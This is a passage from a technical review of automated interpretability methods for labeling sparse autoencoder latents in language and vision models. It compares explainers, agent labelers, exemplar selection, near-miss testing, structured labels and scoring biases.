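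The explainers described so far were general-purpose models prompted to write labels. Since 2024, researchers have also fine-tuned explainers to write labels and simulators to score them. They can also use best-of-k sampling, in which the explainer writes several labels for each unit and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-k sampling raises scores even when none of the labels is better than the others. On a test with 200 excerpts, the measured accuracy of a label that is right 75 percent of the time has a standard error of about 0.03. If an explainer writes five equally good labels and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will score about 0.035 too high on average. That is nearly as large as the difference in detection scores between Llama 8B and Llama 70B. Scoring the selected label again on new excerpts removes this bias.

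*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tunes a model to describe its own internal features. After a small amount of training, the model clearly outperformed methods that rely on prompting alone. It also explained itself better than other models could explain it, even more capable ones. Ranking outside explainers by size would miss this advantage, so the tie between Llama 70B and Claude doesn't show that no explainer could do better.

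### Agents that test their labels

In the standard pipeline, an explainer receives its exemplars once and gets no feedback on whether its label works. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its labels based on how the neurons responded. Newer systems extend this into a longer investigation in which a language model agent runs its own experiments.

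In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built such a system with GPT-5. It starts from the ten excerpts on which a latent fires most strongly and writes four hypotheses about what the latent detects. For each hypothesis, it writes a sentence that should make the latent fire, runs the sentence through the model under study, and measures the activation. It then accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or tries another sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into a label, which may describe more than one pattern.

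One latent of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". It fires on "can't", but it stayed at zero when the agent tried "won't" and "don't". Another latent, in Gemma 2 2B, fires on code that locks a shared resource, and the agent confirmed that "He turned the lock on the door" doesn't activate it. Random non-firing excerpts would rarely have included either kind of sentence.

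Han and colleagues compared the agent with a version of Neuronpedia's one-pass method that also used GPT-5, on ten latents per layer from four layers in each of three models. To measure generative accuracy, they had a language model write new sentences from the label and calculated the share that made the latent fire at more than half the strength of its best exemplar. Averaged over the twelve layers, this was 0.30 for the one-pass method and 0.59 for the agent. Predictive accuracy, a simulation score on held-out excerpts, averaged 0.64 for the one-pass method and 0.71 for the agent, though the agent did not improve on the one-pass score in one layer.

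The larger gain was in generative accuracy, which tests labels much as the agent had when revising them, by writing sentences and checking whether the latent fired. The measure also can't detect a label that is too narrow. EleutherAI gave the example of a latent for "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A model might write only sentences with "don't stop", which would all activate the latent, and the test would miss that the label left out "won't". Still, in the baseline, about 70 percent of sentences written from one-pass GPT-5 labels failed to activate the latent strongly, so many of those labels were probably too broad or wrong. EleutherAI likewise found that many of its own labels did not lead to sentences that activated the latent.

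More hypotheses helped only up to a point. Starting with five gave a predictive accuracy of 0.648, ten gave 0.664 and fifteen gave 0.667.

### An agent that did no better

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne began by looking for bad labels among the first 50 latents of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. They generated the labels with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Delphi, the open library that grew out of EleutherAI's pipeline, then checked each one by hand for accuracy, scope and readability. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38 percent) failed. Because the sample is small, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 52 percent.

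Seven of the failed labels were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the inputs of latents that are better understood by their effect on the output. Two were wrong, including one that described "short substrings" when the latent fires on tokens ending in "u". The remaining three were unclear or too long, including one that used 89 words for "temporal information in formal event announcements".

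The agent they built to fix these failures could test sentences that should or shouldn't activate a latent, compare pairs that differed in one element, try to break its own hypothesis, amplify the latent while the model was writing, and score its label along the way. On 27 latents, they compared its labels with Delphi's and with labels by human interpretability researchers, who had used Neuronpedia's tools for similar experiments:

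| Labeler | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Latents won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of one-pass labels from Llama 70B at $200 per million latents, so the agent's labels cost roughly 1,950 to 8,500 times as much and scored no higher.

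The agent's own behavior caused some of its problems. In several runs it found a correct label, kept refining it and ended with a worse one. On one latent it tested four theories over five rounds, then rephrased the label 45 times for a 2 percent gain in score. It rarely amplified a latent to see how the output changed, since a label about output does not raise detection or fuzzing scores. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi, as one would expect from best-of-k sampling.

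### Why the scores level off

Scores may stop rising because the explainers have already described the latents as well as a short label can. Parkhamchuk and Payne lean toward this view, though they call their evidence weak. They sorted the 27 latents by how much of each latent's total activation came from its most common token. Where that token accounted for at least half, the best of the three labels averaged 91.6 percent. Where it accounted for less than a tenth, the best label averaged 76.7 percent. Delphi and the agent were about two points apart in both groups, so the type of latent mattered far more than the choice between them. But each group had only five latents.

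Paulo and colleagues provide further evidence that the latents themselves affect the scores. With Llama 70B as explainer and scorer, latents from a large SAE on Llama 3.1 8B had median scores of 0.81 on fuzzing and 0.83 on detection. The same explainer and scorer can therefore reach higher medians than the 0.76 and 0.74 for Gemma's latents.

The alternative is that better labels exist but the tests don't score them higher. The human experts' results are better evidence on this than the agent's. If every labeler had reached the limit of how well the latents can be labeled, the experts should have tied with Delphi, but they scored 27 points lower on detection. Either their labels were much worse or the scorer couldn't use them.

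One of the experts' labels covers "so" and "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and "to" in "to date". It scored 59 percent on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent. The expert label includes everything in Delphi's label plus two less common phrases, so a scorer that applied it correctly should have accepted nearly all the excerpts it accepted with Delphi's label. The experts' embedding scores also came within two points of those of the automated methods. Embedding scoring is the one test where no language model has to apply the label's conditions, so this result suggests that the experts had identified the right subject.

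This doesn't prove that the experts' labels were better overall. The study judged label quality by its own criteria, which the experts had set out to meet, and embedding scoring is too lenient a test to show which labels are better. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, human labels tied with those of the best models on detection and fuzzing. The experts on LessWrong wrote detailed labels that covered edge cases and effects on the output, and this style probably explains much of their low score. The scorer was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Giving the same labels to a stronger scorer would show whether the added details are wrong or just hard for Haiku to apply, but the post reports no such test.

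Both explanations seem to be partly right. Some latents get lower scores from every labeler, and a better explainer may not be able to raise them. But a label can also score lower because it is more accurate, so a plateau in detection or fuzzing scores is poor evidence that nobody can describe the remaining latents. Labels can also score well despite errors that a person would catch. Delphi's label for one latent described its input instead of the application-related words it anticipates, and still scored 85.5 percent on detection.

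### Pass rates with newer explainers

Most comparisons of explainers report only average scores, which don't show how many latents fall below a pass mark. One exception is *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its agent uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, to label what activates a latent, how the latent affects the output, and how the two are related.

Before refinement, 8 percent of 250 latents from Gemma 2 2B passed on all three counts. After up to ten rounds of refinement, 80 percent did. The second figure is inflated because the agent refined its labels against the same scores that decided whether they passed. For the input label to pass, at least 80 percent of the sentences written to activate the latent had to do so, and at least 80 percent of the near misses had to leave it inactive. Raising both thresholds to 90 percent cut the overall pass rate from 80 to 50 percent.

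When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged the output labels on the same evidence, it disagreed with DeepSeek's pass-or-fail verdict in 13 percent of cases.

These pass rates can't be compared with the shares computed from detection scores, because a latent can fail here for reasons that detection doesn't test. Of the 250 latents, 215 passed on both input and output, so the unlabeled share for labels of the input alone was at most 14 percent. No study appears to have reported a pass rate on detection or fuzzing for labels written by a frontier model from 2026, so it is still unknown whether such a model would leave fewer latents unlabeled in the standard pipeline than Llama 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

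## Experiments that change the example texts

The exemplars in the prompt are an explainer's only evidence about a latent, so a poor selection can hide a pattern from even a capable model. Experimenters choose which excerpts to include, how many, how long and from which corpus. They also choose the test excerpts, and that choice can affect scores more than any change to the exemplars.

### Strongest, random and stratified exemplars

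The simplest way to choose example texts is to take the excerpts with the strongest activations. These tend to share an obvious subject, but they can be a tiny fraction of the text that activates the latent. If a latent fires 10,000 times in a corpus, its 40 strongest activations are the top 0.4 percent.

A random draw from all the firing excerpts includes weak activations in proportion to how often they occur. A stratified draw sorts the excerpts by activation strength, divides them into ten equal groups (deciles) and takes the same number from each. With 40 exemplars, a stratified draw takes four from each decile and a random draw averages four, so the two methods should give similar labels.

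Paulo and colleagues compared the three methods on more than 500 latents from Gemma 2 9B. They scored every label on their usual 200 excerpts, with the 100 firing ones spread evenly across the deciles. The table gives the median scores, with the middle half of the latents in brackets:

| Exemplars | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) |
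| Random | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) |
| Stratified | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) |

Random and stratified exemplars score almost the same. The strongest exemplars score worse on fuzzing and slightly worse on detection, but best on embedding, perhaps because a label about a single subject resembles the excerpts more than a label meant to cover everything.

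Labels from the strongest exemplars have two opposite effects that the medians don't show. These labels are shorter and more specific, and the scorer rejects non-firing excerpts more reliably with them, but it also misses more firing excerpts, especially in the weakest deciles. Labels from exemplars across the whole activation range also lose accuracy on weak activations, but less steeply. EleutherAI had seen the same pattern on GPT-2, where labels from the strongest exemplars did not generalize to weaker activations.

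One latent in the study fires on "buffer". Given the examples that activated it most strongly, the explainer generated a label about things that separate or protect, such as physical barriers or chemical buffers. Given examples from the whole range of activation strengths, it generated a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrower label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the wider one scored 0.95 and 0.93.

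By contrast, the label for the food latent described earlier scored 0.89 on both tests with the strongest exemplars, but only 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection with random ones. With a pass mark of 0.85, switching from the strongest exemplars to the whole range would move the buffer latent from unlabeled to labeled and do the reverse for the food latent.

Because such moves partly cancel out, the unlabeled share changes less than the verdicts on individual latents. If scores are evenly spread between the lower quartile and the median, a detection pass mark of 0.64 leaves a quarter of the latents unlabeled with stratified exemplars and about 30 percent with the strongest ones. The gap is wider on fuzzing, where a pass mark of 0.69 leaves a quarter unlabeled with stratified exemplars and nearly 40 percent with the strongest.

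### The number of exemplars

Paulo and colleagues also varied how many exemplars the explainer received. The last column applies a detection pass mark of 0.63, with the same assumption about how the scores are spread:

| Exemplars | Fuzzing | Detection | Estimated unlabeled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 (0.62–0.85) | 0.71 (0.58–0.82) | 35% |
| 20 | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.72 (0.60–0.84) | 31% |
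| 40 | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 25% |
| 60 | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) | 0.73 (0.62–0.84) | 27% |

Going from 40 exemplars to 10 adds about ten percentage points to the estimated unlabeled share, roughly as much as replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B as the explainer. The small drop at 60 exemplars is within the sampling error. Paulo and colleagues describe the gain from more exemplars as slight, which is fair for the medians but not for the unlabeled share.

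The number of examples matters when a latent has a secondary pattern. Suppose that the pattern accounts for a tenth of the latent's activations and that the explainer needs at least two examples of it to recognize it. Ten random examples will include the pattern at least twice only 26 percent of the time. With 40 examples, this rises to 92 percent, so adding more would help little.

*FADE* (2025), which introduces a framework for evaluating labels, also reports better labels with more examples in the prompt. Many studies still use few examples. In 2026, Van der Ben and colleagues used the ten strongest excerpts for each latent and called this the standard choice. This choice combines a small number of examples with the narrowest selection. Paulo and colleagues tested those two changes only separately, so their joint effect on the unlabeled share is unknown.

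### Latents that track a long passage

Paulo and colleagues found that changing the length of the exemplars made no significant difference to the scores. They had expected their 32-token exemplars to be long enough for most latents, and a minority that needs more text would barely change a median score.

For that minority, the excerpt leaves out the evidence. In a model like Gemma, a latent's activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. In the 256-token stretches that Paulo and colleagues used, up to 255 earlier tokens could influence whether a latent fired. The explainer gets a 32-token excerpt, which includes an average of only 15.5 tokens before the firing token if that token is equally likely to be anywhere in the excerpt.

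Suppose a latent fires on a person's name only when the passage has already mentioned that person, typically a hundred tokens earlier. The exemplars show a marked "Garcia" in one excerpt and a marked "Okafor" in another, and the explainer writes "surnames". A stronger explainer would not improve the label, because the first mention is outside every excerpt. Even given the correct label, a scorer that sees only 32 tokens could not check whether the name had appeared before, and it might reject most of the firing excerpts. "Surnames" could then outscore the correct label, as long as few of the non-firing excerpts contain a surname.

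There is some direct evidence that cutting text short matters. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) took the example texts published with SAEBench's latents and ran them through the models again. Some texts no longer activated the latent they were meant to illustrate, probably because of truncation. The study dropped all latents that were still activated by fewer than 90 percent of their texts, and it dropped more in wider SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of latents in the 131,000-latent Gemma SAE never fired in stretches of 256 tokens, compared with 5 percent in stretches of 1,024.

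Longer excerpts would require fewer exemplars per prompt or a more capable, expensive explainer. Paulo and colleagues left latents of this kind to future work. Until someone tests them with longer excerpts on both sides, their low scores reflect the excerpt length at least as much as the latents.

### What one corpus can hide

The corpus seems to matter little in the measurements by Paulo and colleagues. The median detection score was 0.74 on their main corpus, RedPajama-v2, and 0.76 on the Pile, which is closer to what the Gemma SAE was trained on. The lower quartile rose more, from 0.63 to 0.67, so a pass mark of 0.67 would leave a quarter of the latents unlabeled on the Pile and about a third on RedPajama.

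This comparison can't show whether a label would be accurate on text from another corpus, because the pipeline draws the exemplars and the test excerpts from the same one. If a latent responds to one thing in news articles and another in fiction, a label written and tested on news articles can pass without describing what the latent responds to in fiction.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that examples from a single corpus can be misleading. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, an early language model from Google, and looked at the ten sentences in each corpus that most strongly activated each neuron they studied. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from a question-answering set built from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events,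 and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone using only one of these corpora would have given the neuron a clear and confident label, but that label would have differed from one corpus to another.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora. Two annotators, who did not know which sets were top sentences and which were random, both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences from neurons, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. They found patterns about as often for random directions in BERT's activation space, in 27 of 33 sets. A pattern in a unit's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents that pattern.

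Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It places sentences about similar subjects close together, and each corpus occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close to each other, so they share a subject whether or not the direction represents that subject. In another corpus, the furthest sentences come from a different part of the space and tend to share a different subject.

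Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, and for 1.9 percent in all four corpora. The 1.9 percent is far more than chance would produce, so some neurons do track something general, but most trends in one corpus did not extend to the others.

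SAE latents should be less prone to this illusion. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so every corpus yields a top ten, even one that contains nothing the neuron represents. A latent is zero on most text and may not fire at all in such a corpus. The risk remains for latents that respond to several things, like the one for "buffer" and "Buffy". In a corpus of television forums, its strongest exemplars might well all be about Buffy.

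### Tests that use only strong activations

The advantage of drawing exemplars from the whole activation range depends on testing the labels across that range too. EleutherAI points out that labels should score higher when the exemplars and the test excerpts come from the same distribution. Paulo and colleagues add that a test on strong activations alone would not reveal the weakness of labels based on the most strongly activating exemplars.

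For the buffer latent, for example, a detection score of 0.74 means that the scorer accepted only 48 of the 100 firing excerpts, assuming it correctly rejected all 100 non-firing ones. The strongest excerpts are nearly all about buffers, so the same label would probably score close to 1 on a test limited to them. With a pass mark of 0.85, the latent would be unlabeled on the stratified test but labeled on the test limited to the strongest excerpts.

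Whether the stratified test is fairer depends on whether weak activations are part of what a latent represents. EleutherAI observes that they tend to be less related to the latent's apparent meaning, especially in smaller SAEs. If they are noise, the stratified test penalizes a label for failing to describe noise. But half of a latent's activations are, by definition, in its lower five deciles, so a reader who wants to know what it means for a latent to be active on a given token needs a label that covers weak activations too.

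### Near misses as non-firing excerpts

Random non-firing excerpts rarely reveal that a label is too broad, as the example of "return" in financial text showed. A harder test uses near misses, which are excerpts that resemble the firing ones but don't activate the latent.

In 2024, EleutherAI found the ten latents with the most similar decoder directions to each latent and used the excerpts on which they fired most strongly as the non-firing examples. Balanced accuracy on detection fell from over 80 percent to about chance, and it recovered as EleutherAI used less similar latents. The drop is overstated because similar latents often fire on the same text, and EleutherAI did not remove the excerpts on which both fired. Some of the scorer's correct answers were therefore counted as errors.

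Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used near misses on which the latent under test was inactive. Their main subject is a problem in SAE training, but they also labeled 100 randomly chosen latents from one SAE on each of eight language models. One model, either Qwen2.5-32B or Mistral-Small-24B, wrote the labels from a mix of strong and weaker exemplars, and the other scored them. The scorer had to separate up to 50 firing excerpts from 50 random non-firing ones, and then from up to 50 near misses. These are the average AUROCs for ordinary SAEs:

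| Model under study | Qwen labels: random | Qwen labels: near misses | Mistral labels: random | Mistral labels: near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
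| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

The score fell in every case, by 0.04 to 0.16. Delisle and Tan also tested the 100 latents whose removal most harmed each model's predictions. Near misses lowered the average for these latents too, except for the Qwen-2.5-7B latents with Mistral's labels, where it rose from 0.586 to 0.625.

Near misses also change which SAE looks best. With Qwen's labels, Gemma-2-9B's latents have the highest average on random excerpts, well ahead of GPT-2's, but the two are level on near misses. Much of Gemma's apparent lead came from labels that were good enough to exclude unrelated text.

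Delisle and Tan report average scores, not pass rates, so the effect on the unlabeled share has to be estimated. Near misses lowered the average score by about 0.12 with Qwen's labels and 0.08 with Mistral's. If the scores are normally distributed with about the same spread as the detection scores in Paulo and colleagues' study, a pass mark that leaves 25 percent of latents unlabeled with random excerpts would leave roughly 40 to 50 percent unlabeled with near misses. That is a bigger change than any of the exemplar choices produced.

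The labels that fail on near misses are mostly too broad, and the usual prompt does little to prevent this. It contains only excerpts on which the latent fires, so the unmarked words in those excerpts are the only evidence of where the latent stays inactive. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles but that Neuronpedia had labeled as third-person singular verbs. Sentences written from the Neuronpedia label did not activate it.

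Near misses can help correct such labels as well as score them. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* searches for sentences that resemble the firing ones but don't fire the latent, and uses them to disprove labels that are too broad. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent write its own prompts to decide between competing labels, and report better results than with labels written in one pass.

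Even a correct label can fail on near misses. Large SAEs often split one concept among several latents, and the split can be arbitrary, as with the latent for "state" and its neighbor for other words beginning with "sta". A short label that names the shared concept won't separate such latents, and choosing different exemplars is unlikely to fix that.

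## Experiments that change the form of the label

An explainer can recognize a latent's pattern and still write a poor label, because most prompts call for a short phrase and some patterns can't be described in one. Researchers have tried giving each latent several labels, writing labels in a formal notation and, for vision models, using pictures instead of words.

### How prompts impose a form

One of Neuronpedia's prompts, adapted from OpenAI's procedure, gives the explainer five exemplars and the unfinished sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find" to complete. That wording makes it hard for the explainer to name a second thing. Another prompt, adapted from EleutherAI's pipeline, gives it 20 exemplars and the instruction to "describe the text latents that are common in the examples". If half the exemplars are about clothing and the other half contain the name Ernest, they have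 nothing in common, so the explainer has to ignore one half or find a phrase vague enough to cover both.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from both prompts. The median label was 55 characters long with the first prompt and 139 with the second. The extra length doesn't always add information. For example, one 111-character label describes a latent that fires on "54".

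### Latents that don't fit in a phrase

The clothing-and-Ernest latent is a real example of a latent with two unrelated triggers. Other latents follow a rule with exceptions, like the one that fires on words beginning with "sta" but not on "state". A phrase that gives only the rule is wrong about the exceptions, but including them makes the phrase longer and harder for a scorer to apply.

Some latents fire at a particular position in a text, regardless of the words there. A label such as "the tenth token" might describe one accurately, but neither the explainer nor the scorer could use it, because an excerpt from the middle of a passage doesn't show its original position. EleutherAI looked for such latents in GPT-2 and found that they make up less than 0.1 percent of any layer, too few to affect the unlabeled share.

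Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier, on the grounds that most of the variation in a latent's activation comes from whether it fires at all. Suppose a latent fires on sums of money, and more strongly on larger ones. Detection and fuzzing score the label "sums of money" as highly as one that also mentions the stronger response to larger sums, so the latent counts as labeled even though its label omits part of its behavior.

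Many latents have none of these problems. EleutherAI searched GPT-2 for latents with at most 20 different tokens among their main activations, then put those tokens into strings of random words. In the early layers, a substantial portion of the latents it sampled still fired, so they didn't depend on the surrounding text. A short label is enough for a latent that fires on one word in any context. Limiting labels to one phrase should therefore be a bigger problem in later layers, where patterns are more complex.

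### Five labels for one latent

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, allowed each unit to have more than one label. Their method, PRISM, collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of a unit's activations and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then labels each cluster using the 20 excerpts in it that activate the unit most strongly.

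Gemini writes ten texts that fit a label, and the label's score is an AUROC, which here measures how reliably the unit is more active on those texts than on 1,000 random ones. Kopf and colleagues tested about 60 units from each of four sets and compared PRISM with one label per unit from earlier work. The earlier labels for GPT-2 XL were OpenAI's original ones, and those for the other three sets came from a method that also uses the unit's effect on the output.

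| Units | Five labels, average | Five labels, best | One label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 latents | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Much of the rise from 0.64 to 0.85 for GPT-2 XL comes from picking the best of five scores. When Kopf and colleagues gave these neurons labels written for other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65. The average PRISM label scored no higher than OpenAI's single label.

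Like the generative accuracy that Han and colleagues used, this test doesn't penalize a label for being too narrow, so it can't measure the main benefit of having several labels, which is that they cover more of what a unit responds to.

For SAE latents, five labels did no better than one. The five labels for each Gemma latent were also more alike than those for any other set, so each of these latents may have one subject and need only one label. But the test is poorly suited to latents because it averages activation over texts of up to 512 tokens, and a latent that fires on one word barely changes that average. As the formula is written, a tie between two texts also counts against the label, and a latent that fires on neither text produces a tie at zero. Such ties could explain why the average for Gemma is below chance.

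PRISM gives every unit five labels, however many triggers it has. Its prompt forbids quoting words from the excerpts, so a latent that fires on one particular word has to be labeled with a broader concept. Labeling takes about nine minutes per unit on one high-end graphics processor, or about 102 days for an SAE with 16,384 latents.

### Labels in separate parts

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi combine the search for counterexamples described earlier with a structured format for the label. They argue that existing labels are too broad and don't account for latents with several meanings. They report that the structured format, together with an explainer that works through a tree of candidates, improves the labels.

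Dividing a label into parts should make it easier to revise. Suppose a label has one part for clothing and another for the name Ernest. If a sentence about shirts doesn't activate the latent, that counts against only the clothing part, which the explainer can narrow to winter clothing, for example, while keeping the other part. If a single phrase covered both, the explainer would have to start again.

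### Labels as patterns

Boggust and colleagues went further and replaced English with a small formal language, which they call semantic regexes. (A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that programmers use to search text.) The language has three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches all forms of a word, and a field matches anything in a category. An explainer can put elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or restrict a pattern to a context. For a latent that fires on times in the afternoon and evening, the label is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

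The language came from a manual survey of thousands of latents on Neuronpedia. It can list unrelated triggers, but it has no operator for "except", position in the text or activation strength, so it helps describe only some of the latents that a phrase can't capture.

In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote and scored labels for 100 latents per layer from three SAEs. These are the averages for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 16,000 latents. Clarity measures how well texts written from the label activate the latent, with 0 for chance. The last column assumes normally distributed scores and a detection pass mark of 0.75:

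| Form of label | Exemplars | Detection | Fuzzing | Clarity | Estimated unlabeled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-style phrase | 5 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 42% |
| EleutherAI-style description | 20 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 16% |
| Semantic regex | 10 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 38% |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language. That is fair for clarity, and in comparisons with the OpenAI-style phrases. But the regexes score 0.07 lower on detection than the EleutherAI-style descriptions, which would more than double the unlabeled share. The detection gaps for the other two SAEs are similar, at 0.05 and 0.06.

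The unlabeled share differs more between the two English forms than between English and regexes. Switching from one Neuronpedia prompt to the other could cut a group's unlabeled share from about 42 to 16 percent. Not all of that drop is due to the form of the label, since the second prompt also includes four times as many exemplars and lays them out differently. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, increasing the number of exemplars from 10 to 40 cut the estimated share by about ten percentage points, so the number of exemplars probably explains a good part of the drop but not all of it.

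Regexes did about as well as the longer labels when a model used them to write new text, but worse when it used them to recognize existing text. This suggests that many regexes are too narrow and cover only some of what activates the latent. Purity scores, which measure how far a latent's high activations are confined to the labeled concept, are consistent with this. The regexes averaged 0.58, compared with 0.77 for the long descriptions.

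The scorer may also misread the notation, which it knows only from a brief definition and a few examples. Boggust and colleagues saw such mistakes both when models wrote labels and when they scored them. Using the larger GPT-4o for both tasks barely helped. On 520 GPT-2 latents, the detection score for regexes rose from 0.81 to 0.82, while the score for the long descriptions stayed at 0.86.

People had less trouble with the regex notation. Twenty-four AI experts at Apple read labels for 12 GPT-2 latents and wrote phrases that should activate each latent, plus one near miss that should not. For nine of the latents, the gap in activation between the two kinds of phrase was at least as large with regexes as with English labels. One participant who read an English label about times "in the 'p.m.' format" took it to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", a mistake nobody made with the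 regex.

English labels did much better than regexes in two cases. In one, the latent fires strongly on days of the week within full sentences but only weakly on "Monday" alone. The regex used category notation for "days of the week", which led many participants to write single words. The English label included "specific events", which prompted longer phrases that activated the latent more strongly.

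Nine out of twelve is weak evidence, since a fair coin would do at least as well about 7 percent of the time. The study also included only latents with accurate labels in both forms, so it shows that people can use a regex when a good one exists, but not whether regexes could label latents that English leaves unlabeled.

Changing the form of the label does not produce a coherent label for latents with many unrelated triggers. Boggust and colleagues give an example in which the explainer listed many alternatives under the heading "syntax", including "by", an opening parenthesis, "last", "then" and an arrow. The notation makes the lack of a common pattern easier to see, whereas a vague English phrase might have hidden it.

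It also shows that one-phrase labels are likely to work less well in later layers. Across 1,000 latents per layer in each of the three SAEs, the average number of elements in a regex rose with depth, and single-element labels became less common. An SAE from a late layer may have a larger unlabeled share than one from an early layer partly because its latents need longer labels.

### Pictures instead of words

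Even a longer label includes only what the explainer puts into words. To measure what is lost in putting exemplars into words, an experimenter can give the scorer the exemplars themselves and compare the results with those from a label. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Activation to Intervention* with latents from two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

For each combination of model and image collection, the experiment used 1,000 latents and five pairs of images per latent. The images in a pair were similar overall, but one activated the latent much more strongly. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, had to pick that image. To guide its choice, it received either the images that most strongly activated the latent, with the active regions highlighted, or a sentence it had written from such images. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

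| Collection | DINOv3, sentence | DINOv3, images | SigLIP 2, sentence | SigLIP 2, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds (birds) | 62.8% | 66.3% | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| CUB (birds) | 59.0% | 64.3% | 59.1% | 63.1% |
| Cars | 61.5% | 67.4% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 74.1% | 74.7% | 71.1% | 71.8% |

Images did better than sentences in all eight comparisons, though the ImageNet gaps are within sampling error. On birds and cars, images averaged 64.6 percent and sentences 60.6 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent, so sentences lost about a quarter of the images' advantage over guessing. Latents in these collections differ in subtler ways, such as the exact color of a bird's tail, which are harder to express in a sentence.

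The loss grew when the evidence was richer. In a smaller test on 200 bird latents, Gu and colleagues added images that barely activate the latent and reconstructed images in which they had turned the latent up or down. They gave these images to the scorer directly or had a model turn them into a sentence first:

| Evidence | Sentence | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest images | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Strongest images and reconstructions | 64.7% | 65.4% |
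| Strongest and weakest images | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 72.9% |

The extra evidence improved accuracy by 9.5 points when the scorer received the images and by 4.2 points when it received a sentence. Only the last gap between the columns is clearly larger than sampling error. The accuracy levels are also uncertain. In another test with 200 latents from the same collection and model, the strongest images alone gave 70.6 percent accuracy. The gap is more reliable than the levels because both columns use the same latents.

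The prompt required exactly one concise sentence, so these results measure the loss from a short description rather than from words in general. A paragraph might have kept more detail. Images may also have an advantage unrelated to understanding the latent, because a scorer can match them by overall resemblance. Gu and colleagues reduced this risk by pairing similar images.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The patterns there are already in text, so describing them may lose less. The effect was also small, which is a reason for caution with language models too. The scorer chose wrongly in about 35 percent of the bird and car pairs when it was given the images and in 39 percent when it had only a sentence, so the limits of a short sentence explain a small part of those errors.

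### A latent with three triggers

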